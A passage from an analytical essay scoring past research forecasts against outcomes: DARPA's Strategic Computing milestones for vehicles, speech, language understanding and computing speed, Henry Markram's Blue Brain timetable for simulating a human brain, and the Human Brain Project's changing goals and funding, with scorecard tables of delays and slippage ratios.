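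The demonstrations were partly to blame. DARPA had added several to the original schedule, and the engineers spent months preparing for each, making over 400 test runs in the two months before one of them. They preferred safe components to promising ones because a public failure would have been embarrassing. The army also showed little interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and white, and would make an easy target.

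Some participants blame budget cuts instead. In 1986 Congress and the Reagan administration cut funding for defence research, and the budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million within the year. Several applications did not get the parallel machines they expected. This probably slowed work on the vehicle, but Roland and Shiman judge that vision improved least with extra computing power of all the programme's AI fields. The computers could take in the pictures, but no one had a program that could interpret them as well as a person.

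### ALVINN and the road to 80 km/h

The 80 km/h was reached with an artificial neural network, a method that DARPA's planners had left out. Such a network is a program made of many simple connected units, which learns by adjusting the strength of the connections until its outputs match a set of examples. Researchers had largely neglected neural networks for nearly 20 years before a practical way of training networks with several layers revived interest in them in the 1980s. At Carnegie Mellon, Dean Pomerleau used one to build ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network). It learned to steer from examples of a person driving. It also learned which features of the road mattered, which removed much of the manual adjustment that had occupied Martin Marietta's engineers. By 1991 ALVINN was driving on roads at over 80 km/h.

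This was a year late, and a group outside the programme had already gone faster. By 1989 a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had driven a vehicle at 100 km/h on the autobahn, using software that tracked a few features, such as the edges of the road, and relied on motorways being smooth and gently curved. Shadows, puddles and dirt could confuse the software, and like ALVINN, which only steered, it did not check for obstacles. The Munich group met the goal early if it was only to drive at 80 km/h on a road, but nobody met it in time if the vehicle also had to avoid obstacles, as DARPA's had to from 1986.

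DARPA's planners also estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. The Munich vehicle used 12 computers of 10 million instructions per second each, which together is about one eightieth of the lower figure. The comparison is not quite fair, because DARPA's estimate also covered recognising landmarks and obstacles in open country. Still, driving fast on a good road took far less computing than the planners had thought, and driving slowly across a field was harder than one would guess from the speeds in their schedule.

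### Speech and language

The speech goals are the most detailed in the plan. For each, the planners specified the number of words, whether the system must understand any speaker or only one it has adapted to, how strict the grammar is, and how much noise and stress the speaker is under. By fiscal year 1988, which ended on 30 September, a system was to recognise sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary after adapting to the speaker. By fiscal year 1992, the goal was a 10,000-word vocabulary, in natural grammar, for any speaker, in moderate noise. The planners gave no error rate for any of these goals, which is a serious omission because a system can have a 10,000-word vocabulary and still get half the words wrong.

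From 1987 DARPA ran regular public tests in which different laboratories' systems transcribed the same recordings. The early tests used questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. In spring 1988 Kai-Fu Lee of Carnegie Mellon reported that his system, Sphinx, got about 94% of the words right when a simple grammar limited which words could follow one another, and about 71% without it. Sphinx did not need to adapt to the speaker, so it beat the 1988 goal a few months early.

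In November 1992 the laboratories transcribed sentences that volunteers had read aloud from the Wall Street Journal, with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words. Even the best systems got more than one word in ten wrong on the larger vocabulary. The volunteers read into good microphones in quiet rooms, whereas the goal specified moderate noise. Roland and Shiman write that systems of the planned kind were running by the end of the programme and that speech recognition exceeded the plan's numbers. They are right about vocabulary, to within a couple of months, but the public tests don't support the claim about noise.

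The plan had separate cockpit goals, which were to recognise 100 words from a known speaker in severe noise by 1986 and 200 words from any speaker under high stress by 1989. The public tests did not cover these conditions, so they do not show whether anyone reached either goal.

The language goal for 1986 was a program that could answer typed questions about a database. IRUS met this goal about a month early, in a demonstration to DARPA and the navy in August 1986. It had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and answered questions about the Pacific Fleet in the terms its staff normally used.

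DARPA's planners also wanted a program that could read text, pick out and store the key events, and retrieve them later "with an accuracy of no less than" 95%. They set no date for this goal, but the last language goal in the plan falls in fiscal year 1993. The Message Understanding Conferences began testing this ability publicly in 1987. In 1992 the competing programs read news reports about terrorism in Latin America and filled in a form for each attack, listing the attackers, victims, place and weapons. The score combined the share of the facts that a program found with the share of its answers that were right. The best score was about 56 out of 100 in 1992 and about 53 in 1993, when the programs read business news. This score is stricter than simple accuracy, but not by enough to explain the gap between these results and the 95% goal.

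Roland and Shiman nevertheless conclude that the language work exceeded its milestones, citing error rates and vocabulary sizes. That may be true of programs such as IRUS, which only have to translate a user's question about a known database, but it is not true of reading free text.

### Computing speed

The planners wanted a signal-processing system that could carry out a billion operations per second by 1986, and one that could carry out a trillion by the end of the decade. They did not say what counted as an operation. Processing a radar signal mostly requires multiplying numbers with decimal points (a floating-point operation), which is much harder for a computer than adding two whole numbers.

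Thinking Machines, a start-up that DARPA supported, began selling its Connection Machine in 1986. The machine had up to 65,536 very simple processors working in step, which together could do at least a billion whole-number additions per second. If any operation counts, DARPA met its goal of a billion operations per second on time. However, the plan described a different design for signal processing, in which data moves along a row of processors and each processor does one step of the work. Carnegie Mellon built a machine of this type, Warp, which was working in 1986 with ten processors and a peak of 100 million floating-point operations per second, a tenth of the goal. Its successor iWarp, which Carnegie Mellon developed with Intel, passed a billion in 1990.

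No machine came near a trillion operations per second by 1990. In June 1993 the fastest computer was a later Connection Machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which reached about 60 billion floating-point operations per second on a standard test. ASCI Red, which Intel built for the Department of Energy, was the first to pass a trillion, in December 1996. It used thousands of ordinary processors in parallel, as the planners had expected, but came six years later than they had forecast.

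### Pilot's Associate and battle management

DARPA gave no date for a working Pilot's Associate in the main text of its plan. The Associate was to consist of several expert systems that would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats, suggest tactics and manage communication with the pilot. In February 1986 DARPA and the air force hired two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft. Each company paid half the cost of its team's work, hoping to gain an advantage in the competition for the next fighter.

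A computer assistant for fighter pilots has to keep up with combat. In the 1988 demonstration, the computers took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, six times slower than real time. DARPA's charts had expert systems running five times faster than real time by 1993, so that they could explore what might happen next. Meeting that target required a thirtyfold speedup in five years. The planners expected the electronics of ordinary single-processor computers to speed up by only 20 to 30% a year, or a factor of 2.5 to 3.7 over five years. The rest had to come from parallel machines or better programs.

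The software was also a disappointment. DARPA had hired two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build a general-purpose expert system that engineers could fill with the rules for any task. Their software was much less powerful and versatile than DARPA had expected, and the applications came to rely on programs each written for a single task. The air force never put the Pilot's Associate into service.

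Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, write that the vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed". All three worked on AI programmes at DARPA, so they were acknowledging their own agency's failures. They add that these failures contributed to several decades of separate research on vision, language and planning.

The navy's application went much better. Its engineers set up a test room next to the Pacific Fleet's operations centre in Hawaii, using the same data as the centre. Navy staff tried each version and told the engineers what to change. By 1987 an expert system, FRESH, was helping staff track which ships were ready for duty, and it did in 90 minutes what had taken them 15 hours. Roland and Shiman call the fleet system the most successful of the original applications. But it was only part of what the plan described. FRESH was the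 first of five planned expert systems, and by the autumn of 1987 the engineers had started on only one of the others. The plan had also promised a system that would guess the enemy's intentions and simulate the outcome of each possible response.

### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

In October 2000, Congress set the armed forces a new goal for unmanned vehicles in the defence authorisation act for the following year. One third of operational ground combat vehicles were to be unmanned by 2015. The act used the phrase "remotely controlled technology", so a tank that a soldier steered from a distance would have counted. Popular accounts often misreported the goal as a third of all military vehicles driving themselves, which is much harder.

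DARPA offered a prize, the Grand Challenge, for a driverless car that could cross more than 130 miles of desert trails, rather than again giving a single contractor a list of demonstrations. In 2004 no entrant lasted 30 minutes. In 2005 five vehicles finished, and a Stanford University team under Sebastian Thrun won at an average of about 30 km/h. In a note accompanying the article by Brachman and colleagues, Thrun credits the contest with the birth of the modern self-driving car and recalls that it led to the Google project that became Waymo. Thrun had a stake in the contest, but the link between its teams and the first commercial robotaxis is well documented.

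The army did not get its unmanned fleet. It used thousands of small remote-controlled robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly to deal with bombs, but these were not combat vehicles. In 2009 the Defense Department cancelled the vehicle part of Future Combat Systems, the modernisation programme that was supposed to supply larger robots. The army's tanks and infantry fighting vehicles still had crews on board in 2015, as they do today.

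### Scorecard

The slippage ratios count from 28 October 1983, the date of the plan, except the one for the congressional goal, which counts from October 2000. DARPA dropped its remaining vehicle milestones in late 1987, so the goals for 1989 and 1990 are classed as replaced, and the date given for each is when someone else reached the same speed. The off-road date, from the 2005 Grand Challenge, is the latest possible one, because other vehicles may well have reached 10 km/h across open country earlier.

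| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | 10 km/h on roads | 31 Dec 1985 | Met on time, Nov 1985, or met late, 1986; accounts differ | Up to 1 year | Up to 1.5 |
| Same | 80 km/h on roads | 31 Dec 1990 | Replaced; Munich group met it by 1989, without detecting obstacles | At least 1 year early | At most 0.9 |
| Same | 80 km/h on roads, by a US vehicle | 31 Dec 1990 | Replaced; ALVINN met it in 1991, without detecting obstacles | Up to 1 year | Up to 1.1 |
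| Same | 5 km/h off road | 31 Dec 1987 | Met on time or slightly late, on chosen routes | Up to 8 months | Up to 1.2 |
| Same | 10 km/h off road | 31 Dec 1989 | Replaced; others met it by Oct 2005 at the latest | Up to 16 years | Up to 3.6 |
| DARPA | Vision good enough for reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 30 Sept 1992 | Replaced, 1987 | – | – |
| Same | Speech, 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker | 30 Sept 1988 | Met on time, spring 1988 | About 5 months early | 0.9 |
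| Same | Speech, 10,000 words, any speaker | 30 Sept 1992 | Met late, by Nov 1992, on vocabulary alone | Up to 2 months | 1.0 |
| Same | Speech in a cockpit, 100 then 200 words | 30 Sept 1986 and 1989 | Unscorable; no public test | – | – |
| Same | Answering typed questions about a database | 30 Sept 1986 | Met on time, Aug 1986 | 1 month early | Just under 1 |
| Same | Extracting events from text, 95% accurate | 30 Sept 1993 | Missed; best public scores 53 to 56 out of 100 | – | – |
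| Same | 1 billion operations per second, of any kind | 31 Dec 1986 | Met on time, 1986 | None | At most 1.0 |
| Same | 1 billion floating-point operations per second, on the planned design | 31 Dec 1986 | Met late, 1990 | Up to 4 years | Up to 2.3 |
| Same | 1 trillion operations per second | 31 Dec 1990 | Met by others, Dec 1996 | 6 years | 1.8 |
| Same | General-purpose expert system, five times faster than real time | 31 Dec 1993 | Replaced by programs for single tasks | – | – |
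| Same | Working Pilot's Associate | None in the main text | Unscorable; never in service | – | – |
| US Congress, 2000 | One third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 31 Dec 2015 | Missed | Nearly 11 years so far | At least 1.7 |

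## The Blue Brain Project and the timetable for simulating a human brain

The Blue Brain Project was a Swiss attempt to simulate brain tissue cell by cell on a supercomputer. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) and IBM launched it in June 2005, and it closed at the end of 2024. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, told an audience in 2009 that his team could build a brain within ten years, and in 2012 he published a chart that forecast a complete human brain simulation in 2023. He based his dates mainly on how fast supercomputers were improving, whereas DARPA's planners had based theirs on what several fields of research might deliver. The computers arrived nearly on schedule, so the project is a useful test of whether a lack of computing power was what held brain simulation back.

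### How a cell-level simulation works

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to contacts called synapses, where it releases chemicals that raise or lower the voltage in the next neuron. If that voltage rises far enough, the next neuron fires its own spike.

Modellers start with recordings from real cells. Markram's laboratory pressed the tips of microscopic glass pipettes against neurons to measure their electrical behaviour, and reconstructed the branching shapes of hundreds of them in three dimensions. The computer divides each neuron into short segments, called compartments, and treats each one as a small electrical circuit. The voltage V in a compartment follows the equation

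C dV/dt = I − Σ g(V − E)

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current arriving from neighbouring compartments and from synapses. The sum runs over the types of ion channel, which are pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. For each type, g measures how easily current flows through the channels, and E is the voltage at which the current stops. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley of Cambridge won a Nobel Prize for working out how g changes with voltage.

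The modellers then fill a block of virtual tissue with these cells, in the proportions found in real tissue. They cannot measure every synapse, so a program places them by rule. Markram (2009) explained in *A brain in a supercomputer* that the cells' branches cross in millions of places, and a synapse can form at each crossing. The program keeps some of these crossings so that the numbers match what anatomists have counted. Finally, the supercomputer solves all the equations in small time steps, typically 0.025 milliseconds, so one second of brain activity takes 40,000 rounds of calculation for every compartment of every cell.

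Many simulations use a much simpler cell, the point neuron, which has no branches. It adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in their *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that simulating a mouse neuron with one to five compartments takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second. A detailed neuron has hundreds of compartments. Neuron counts alone are therefore a poor guide to how much of a brain someone has simulated.

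### The dates

Markram gave the 2009 talk on 22 July at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. He began by saying the mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. He ended by saying that it was not impossible to build a brain, that "we can do it within 10 years", and that if the team succeeded, they would send a hologram to speak at the conference. Fildes's BBC report, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, quoted him as saying "a human brain", but the transcript has "a brain". The opening of the talk and the talking hologram strongly suggest that he meant a human brain, although a defender could argue that a rat's brain would have counted.

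Markram (2012) published the chart in Scientific American in June 2012, while he was competing for up to €1 billion of European Union money for the Human Brain Project, a larger programme built on the same vision. The chart, headed "More Computer = More Brain", plotted each model against the speed and memory of the computer it would need. Its basic unit was the cortical column, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

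| Year | Model | Neurons, from the chart's own multiples | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | One column | 10,000 | – |
| 2011 | 100 columns (a "mesocircuit") | 1 million | 100 times in 3 years |
| 2014 | Whole rodent brain, 100 mesocircuits | 100 million | 100 times in 3 years |
| 2023 | Whole human brain, 1,000 rodent brains | 100 billion | 1,000 times in 9 years |

To keep to this schedule, the models had to grow about 4.6-fold a year until 2014 and about 2.2-fold a year after that. Markram wrote that a petaflop computer, which performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, was enough to simulate a rat brain of 200 million neurons. He wrote that a human brain of 89 billion neurons would need an exaflop computer, which is a thousand times faster, and he expected the first one around 2020. These estimates are consistent, since an exaflop computer would provide about 11 million operations per second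 for each human neuron, more than the 5 million a petaflop computer would provide for each rat neuron.

Two of the four dates had already passed when the article appeared, so only 2014 and 2023 were forecasts. Markram hedged them a little, writing that scientists "could be running" the first human brain simulations by the end of the decade and that the goal depended on getting enough funding. The European Commission at least broadly met that condition when it selected the Human Brain Project in January 2013.

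### What Blue Brain built

The team completed an initial model of a rat's cortical column in November 2007, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*. In 2008 it gave the model a simulated electrical pulse, and spikes spread through the column and oscillated between its layers, as they do in slices of living brain. The team refined the model for several more years and in October 2015 published what it called a first draft of a neocortical microcircuit. The draft had about 31,000 neurons and nearly 40 million synapses, and it reproduced the results of a range of earlier experiments on live animals. It was a serious achievement by 82 scientists, but it was only about three times the size of the column that the chart had dated to 2008.

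The mesocircuit is harder to date. Blue Brain may have had a million neurons running in some form in 2011, but this is not on its timeline, and in the 2012 article Markram still described modelling an entire brain region as the next step. The first published model of that size came in September 2023. It covered part of a young rat's somatosensory cortex (the area that handles touch) and had more than 4 million neurons modelled in detail, with more than 14 billion connections.

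For the mouse, the team published wiring rules for the whole neocortex in 2019. The rules generated a wiring plan with 10 million neurons and 88 billion synapses, but not a running simulation. The team called it "a null model" in the paper's title, meaning a baseline for comparison with real wiring.

When the Blue Brain Project closed, its leaders defined the accomplished mission in *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* as overcoming most of the obstacles to semi-automatically building model mouse brains and models of parts of rat and human brains. The project would leave behind a reference model of the whole mouse brain, detailed for most regions and simplified for the less-known ones. The leaders cautioned that the models represent average tissue and "are not exact digital twins" of a specific brain.

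The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* give a more generous impression, listing 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses as "modeled". Seventy million is the count for the whole mouse brain, but 88 billion is the 2019 figure for the neocortex alone, so the two numbers probably describe different models.

### Larger simulations by other groups

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that reaches 442 petaflops on the standard ranking test. The simulation had about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions, according to *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* from the Allen Institute, the Seattle research organisation that supplied the biological data. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to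 compute. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project at the institute, told GeekWire (2025) that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

The simulation was also simplified. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the developers of the simulation software, describes the neurons as "perisomatic" models, in which only the area around the cell body has active ion channels and the branches conduct passively. The simulation had less than a third of the 88 billion synapses that Blue Brain's rules had produced for the same part of the brain. Arkhipov said the model lacked plasticity (the brain's ability to change its own connections), the effects of chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and detailed sensory input.

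Other groups have matched the human brain's neuron count by using much simpler cells. A Chinese team published a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses in December 2024. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported one in *CerebroSim* with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, running on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used point neurons and took the brain's layout, and roughly how strongly its areas are connected, from magnetic resonance scans. The program drew the individual synapses at random. They report a computing speed of 24.44 petaflops, but not how much brain time a run covered, so the simulation's speed relative to real time is unknown.

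Storing 100 trillion synapses takes an enormous amount of memory. Feng and colleagues avoided much of this by regenerating a neuron's synapses from a random seed each time the neuron fired. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works because the wiring is random and never changes. It could not regenerate the measured wiring of a real brain, and it would have trouble with synapses that change with learning.

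### Data or computing power?

In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, became the first supercomputer to pass an exaflop on the standard test. Markram had expected the first such machine around 2020, using about 20 megawatts, and Frontier used about 21. His forecast for the hardware was good, but no simulation of a human brain followed.

Many researchers now think missing data was the tighter limit. Zanichelli and colleagues call brain models "severely data-constrained". They point out that nobody has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and that electron-microscope maps of individual synapses cover only about a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Even a complete wiring map would not show how strong each synapse is or how each cell responds to its inputs.

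Markram agreed in 2012 that nobody could measure all the wiring, but he planned to discover the rules by which brains grow and have a computer apply them. He was partly right, because the rules produced a microcircuit that behaved in several ways like real tissue. But researchers need data to find such rules and more data to check them, and they had much less data for the rest of the brain than for the few regions that Markram's laboratory had studied for years.

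The rodent brain is the best place to test the claim, because by Markram's own estimate the petaflop machines running in 2012 were powerful enough to simulate one. Yet 2014 passed without a simulated rodent brain. His estimate was probably too low. If run time scales in proportion to the number of neurons and the speed of the machine, a one-petaflop computer would need more than three and a half days to simulate one second of activity in a 200-million-neuron rat brain at the Fugaku team's level of detail. Researchers could have demonstrated a rat brain at that speed, but they could hardly have experimented with it. So computing power did limit the project, even at the rodent stage.

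The roundworm *C. elegans* is a cleaner comparison because computing power is no obstacle to simulating its 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Yet sceptics still complain that there is no convincing digital worm, as Schons acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The best worm models reproduce some specific behaviours, according to the 2025 emulation report, which Schons co-wrote. By contrast, whole-brain models of the fruit fly, built on a measured wiring map, have correctly predicted some of the circuits involved in feeding and grooming. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes one such model with about 100,000 simple neurons and 50 million synapses. Good wiring data seems to help a great deal, but the worm shows that it is not sufficient.

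The human-scale simulations also support the explanation that too little data was available. Feng and colleagues had an exascale machine, but they left out plasticity because biologists did not know enough to set its parameters across the whole brain. They also mention an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals from brain scanners.

Computing also remains an obstacle. Arkhipov estimates that a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons would fit on Fugaku at the same level of detail, but a human brain has 14 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits for mammal brains are now memory and the connections between processors. The figures from Japan and China are consistent with this, as the Fugaku team used less than 2% of its machine's peak speed and Feng and colleagues used about 1% of theirs.

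Some of these judges have a stake in the answer. Arkhipov works for an institute that collects brain data, and he co-authored the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Jun Igarashi, who also worked on the Fugaku simulation, blames insufficient computing power and insufficient measurements equally in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025). He expects a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put a faithful copy of the human brain "a few decades away".

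Missing data was probably a bigger obstacle than limited computing power to building a simulation that behaves like a particular animal's brain, and it still is. Neither the data nor the computers are sufficient yet to simulate a human brain using detailed models of its cells.

### Markram's defence

The ten years had passed by 2019. The Genetic Literacy Project (2019) reprinted part of an article on Markram that included the sentence "He did not succeed." The sceptics interviewed for it did not object to simulating parts of the brain, but all wanted research questions to drive the work. In 2020 an interviewer asked Markram whether he had failed, and his answer is in Mackenzie's *The Markram Interviews Part Three*.

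Markram said that his public statements were meant as a vision, and that the media's version of the goal differed from the milestones in the grants. Independent scientists reviewed those milestones regularly, and the project amended them as circumstances changed. He listed ten that the team had passed, from a method for reproducing any recorded neuron's electrical behaviour (2007) to an atlas of every cell in the mouse brain (2018). The eleventh, a first draft of the whole mouse brain, was due "by 2024-2028". He had expected neuroscientists to start sharing data on a large scale and to agree on standards for labelling it, and he had hoped for excitement about building the brain together. He said that progress on sharing had fallen short of a global standard. He also defended ambitious timelines, saying they force people to work out what a goal would require.

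Markram's distinction between vision and grant is fair, and an assessment of the project should consider both. The milestones he listed do concern methods and pieces of rodent brain, not a human brain by 2019. But the dates came from Markram, not the media. He gave the ten-year date on stage, and the 2023 date appeared in an article under his name. Blue Brain's own timeline also lists simulating the whole human brain as a key objective of the proposal that its consortium sent to the European Commission in 2010.

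The milestones have held up well in substance. In 2020 Markram said that papers on the somatosensory cortex, thalamus and hippocampus were still in preparation, and all three models came out in 2023 or 2024. The thalamus model had 14,000 neurons and 6 million synapses. But he gave no due dates for the first ten milestones, so his list doesn't show whether the team reached them on time. He also said that the milestones had brought the team "very close" to a complete digital brain. This fits the rest of the interview only if he meant a mouse brain, because he later said that a human brain would need a computer a thousand times more powerful than the one he was using and was not yet on the project's roadmap.

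The argument about data sharing is weaker, because much of what the models lacked, such as recordings of every neuron in a brain, did not exist for anyone to share. More sharing would still have helped. The 2019 wiring rules came from combining two large existing datasets, and the Fugaku team relied on the Allen Institute's public databases. Markram had written in 2012 that much of the necessary data already existed and was just hard to access, which now looks like the more important mistake. He also did not say in the talk that his ten-year forecast depended on other laboratories changing how they shared data.

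Whether the team met the 2024–2028 date for the mouse brain depends on what "first draft" means. The project announced a reference model when it closed, and its *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* lists a 2024 preprint on generating wiring for the entire mouse brain, but no paper reporting a simulation of the whole mouse brain. Markram had promised to build the brain and did not say it would be running by then, so the lenient reading, under which the team met the date, is reasonable.

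### Scorecard

The ratios for the 2009, 2012 and 2020 forecasts count from the date of each forecast. The ratio for the mesocircuit counts from June 2005, when the project began, because the date forecast for it had passed by the time the chart came out. The 2008 column has no ratio because the chart presented it as already built. The delays for a rodent brain depend on whether the draft mouse model of 2024 counts as a complete brain.

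| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009 talk | Detailed model of a human brain | 22 July 2019 | Missed | Over 7 years so far | At least 1.7 |
| Same | Detailed model of any mammal's whole brain | 22 July 2019 | Met late, end of 2024, if the draft mouse model counts; otherwise missed | 5 years, or over 7 so far | 1.5, or at least 1.7 |
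| Markram, 2012 chart | Column of 10,000 neurons | 31 Dec 2008 | Met on time, Nov 2007; fuller version published Oct 2015 | 1 year early | – |
| Same | 100 columns, 1 million neurons | 31 Dec 2011 | Met late, by Sept 2023; no published evidence for 2011 | Up to 12 years | Up to 2.8 |
| Same | Whole rodent brain | 31 Dec 2014 | Met late, end of 2024, if the draft mouse model counts; otherwise missed | 10 years, or nearly 12 so far | 4.9, or at least 5.6 |
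| Same | Whole human brain, detailed cells | 31 Dec 2023 | Replaced by a mouse brain, by 2020 | – | – |
| Same | 86 billion neurons, any level of detail | 31 Dec 2023 | Met by others, by Dec 2024 | Up to 1 year | Up to 1.1 |
| Same | 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, any level of detail | 31 Dec 2023 | Met by others, by Sept 2026 | Up to 2.7 years | Up to 1.2 |
| Markram, 2012 article | First exaflop computer | 31 Dec 2020 | Met by others, May 2022 | 1.4 years | 1.2 |
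| Mackenzie, 2020 interview | First draft of a whole mouse brain | 31 Dec 2028 | Met on time, end of 2024, by the project's own account; a running simulation is not yet due | 4 years early | About 0.5 |

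## The Human Brain Project: changed goals and the final evaluation

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European research programme that began in October 2013, with Henry Markram of Blue Brain as its best-known leader. Most people knew it as a plan to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. When it ended in September 2023, nobody had simulated a human brain in the way Markram had described, and the project's managers said it had built a shared digital platform for brain researchers. A year later, the experts who assessed it for the European Commission judged it a success on those terms.

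### What the consortium promised, 2010–2013

In October 2010, Markram's consortium wrote in an early proposal for the Human Brain Project that its main goal was "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". It planned to solve every technological problem involved in simulating the brain down to the level of molecules, build an exascale supercomputer and connect the finished models to robots. It also described an early test, saying that a model able to steer around obstacles or remember where a reward was would be a major breakthrough. It gave no dates for any of this.

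The Human Brain Project began as a proposal for a competition. According to Stefan Theil's October 2015 Scientific American article, *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, the European Commission began planning "flagship" projects of at least €1 billion each in 2009, largely to help European industry catch up in computing. A jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission never published, chose the Human Brain Project and a project on the material graphene from six finalists. Christoph Ebell, who became the brain project's executive director during its later troubles, said the promises grew when someone in a meeting would ask for a more exciting version and soon everyone, including the scientists, was repeating it.

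The Human Brain Project's official wording was more careful than Markram's 2012 magazine chart, which forecast a simulated brain for 2023. In its 2012 report to the Commission, the consortium wrote that the project should "lay the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research based on information and communication technology. *Pioneering digital neuroscience*, the project's closing brochure, repeated that sentence in 2023. The sentence does not mention a simulated brain.

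The 2013 grant proposal combined the two ideas. The consortium planned to build a computing infrastructure for brain research around the world "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" (quoted in the Commission's evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). The word "ultimately" removed the deadline, and the goal was also different from simulating the brain's cells, because a machine might match the brain's abilities without copying its biology.

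The official description of the first grant, in the EU's research database CORDIS, is easier to score. The project was to last ten years and deliver first versions of six platforms in the first 36 months, for brain data, brain simulation, supercomputing, medical data, neuromorphic computing (chips that work somewhat like networks of neurons) and robots with simulated brains. It released all six in March 2016, about half a year early.

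Readers of the grant alone would therefore have expected an infrastructure, with emulation as a distant hope, while readers of Markram's article would have expected a simulated brain by 2023.

### The open letter and the mediation

In 2014 the project's leaders removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core programme. In July several hundred scientists sent the Commission an open letter that criticised the project's governance and scientific approach and asked for an independent steering committee. More than 800 people eventually signed, and they threatened to boycott the project. Some signatories worked in cognitive neuroscience and so had an interest in the outcome.

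The project's board responded by setting up a mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre, one of the project's partners. The committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project, and all but two sided with the critics on almost every point. Research Professional News dates the committee's report to 19 March 2015. Pipa and colleagues date it to March 2014, which is four months before the letter that prompted it. FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders* (2015), a set of slides from the project, has the same misprint.

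The mediators found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed money among 112 institutions, and that some of it went to their own projects. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards he reported to. Theil's article strongly criticised these arrangements, even though the magazine had published Markram's own forecast and shared a part-owner with Frontiers, the scientific publisher he co-founded. The Commission's reviewers reached a similar view in the same month. According to Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, they wanted changes to how the project made decisions and how its groups worked together. The project nevertheless described that review as positive in its slides.

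The mediators made six recommendations about the science. They wanted the project to:

1. set concrete long-term objectives that it could achieve in the time available;
2. concentrate on fewer activities;
3. build models at several scales that complement each other, together with the computing platforms to run them;
4. bring cognitive and systems neuroscience into the project;
5. spend part of the budget on open calls for researchers outside it;
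6. describe its mission clearly and faithfully.

The mediators thought that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and had lost scientific credibility as a result. They also asked the directors to split the planned simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

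The project dissolved its three-member executive committee and gave its powers to a governing board of 22. It reinstated cognitive neuroscience and planned to make every group, including Markram's, reapply for money every two years. In Science Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, Zachary Mainen, who had helped organise the letter, said it was unclear whether the project would carry out any of the wider scientific recommendations.

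### The later grant agreements

The project moved away from its emulation goal gradually. Under the agreement for 2016 to 2018, its first objective was to create and operate a European research infrastructure, according to FLAG-ERA's *FLAG ERA JTC 2017 HBP* (2017). The project's summary of the same period, in CORDIS's *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 1*, still described a strategy to understand the brain "and emulate its computational capabilities". By the end of the next agreement, in 2020, the project had created a legal body to run the infrastructure, which it named EBRAINS.

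CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists seven objectives for the project's final phase, from 2020 to 2023. The first three were to establish EBRAINS, to provide a multilevel atlas of the human brain, and to "increase capacity" for modelling the activity of the human brain network. The other four concerned robots and neuromorphic hardware, data on brain states, benefits for patients, and ethics. The list did not include emulation or a complete simulated brain.

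The consortium had therefore replaced the goal by 2020, but the exact date is unclear. The mediators had asked for a clear statement of the project's purpose, but the only sign of the change in the grant summaries was that a phrase had disappeared.

### €1 billion or €607 million

The €1 billion headline budget combined EU money with about $570 million that national governments were expected to add. By late 2015, few of them had committed anything. The mediators also reported that EU funding had been cut while the scientific goals were widening.

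Pipa and colleagues write that the project had received €607 million in EU funding by 2023. The Human Brain Project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) gives the same figure, with a footnote saying "including partner contributions". If the footnote is correct, the EU paid less than €607 million. Either way, the project received about 60% of the headline sum.

The larger funding figure still appears in the press. *Building better brain collaboration online*, published in The Conversation, says the American BRAIN Initiative had received over $3 billion by 2022, three times as much as the Human Brain Project. Compared with €607 million, it is more than four times as much.

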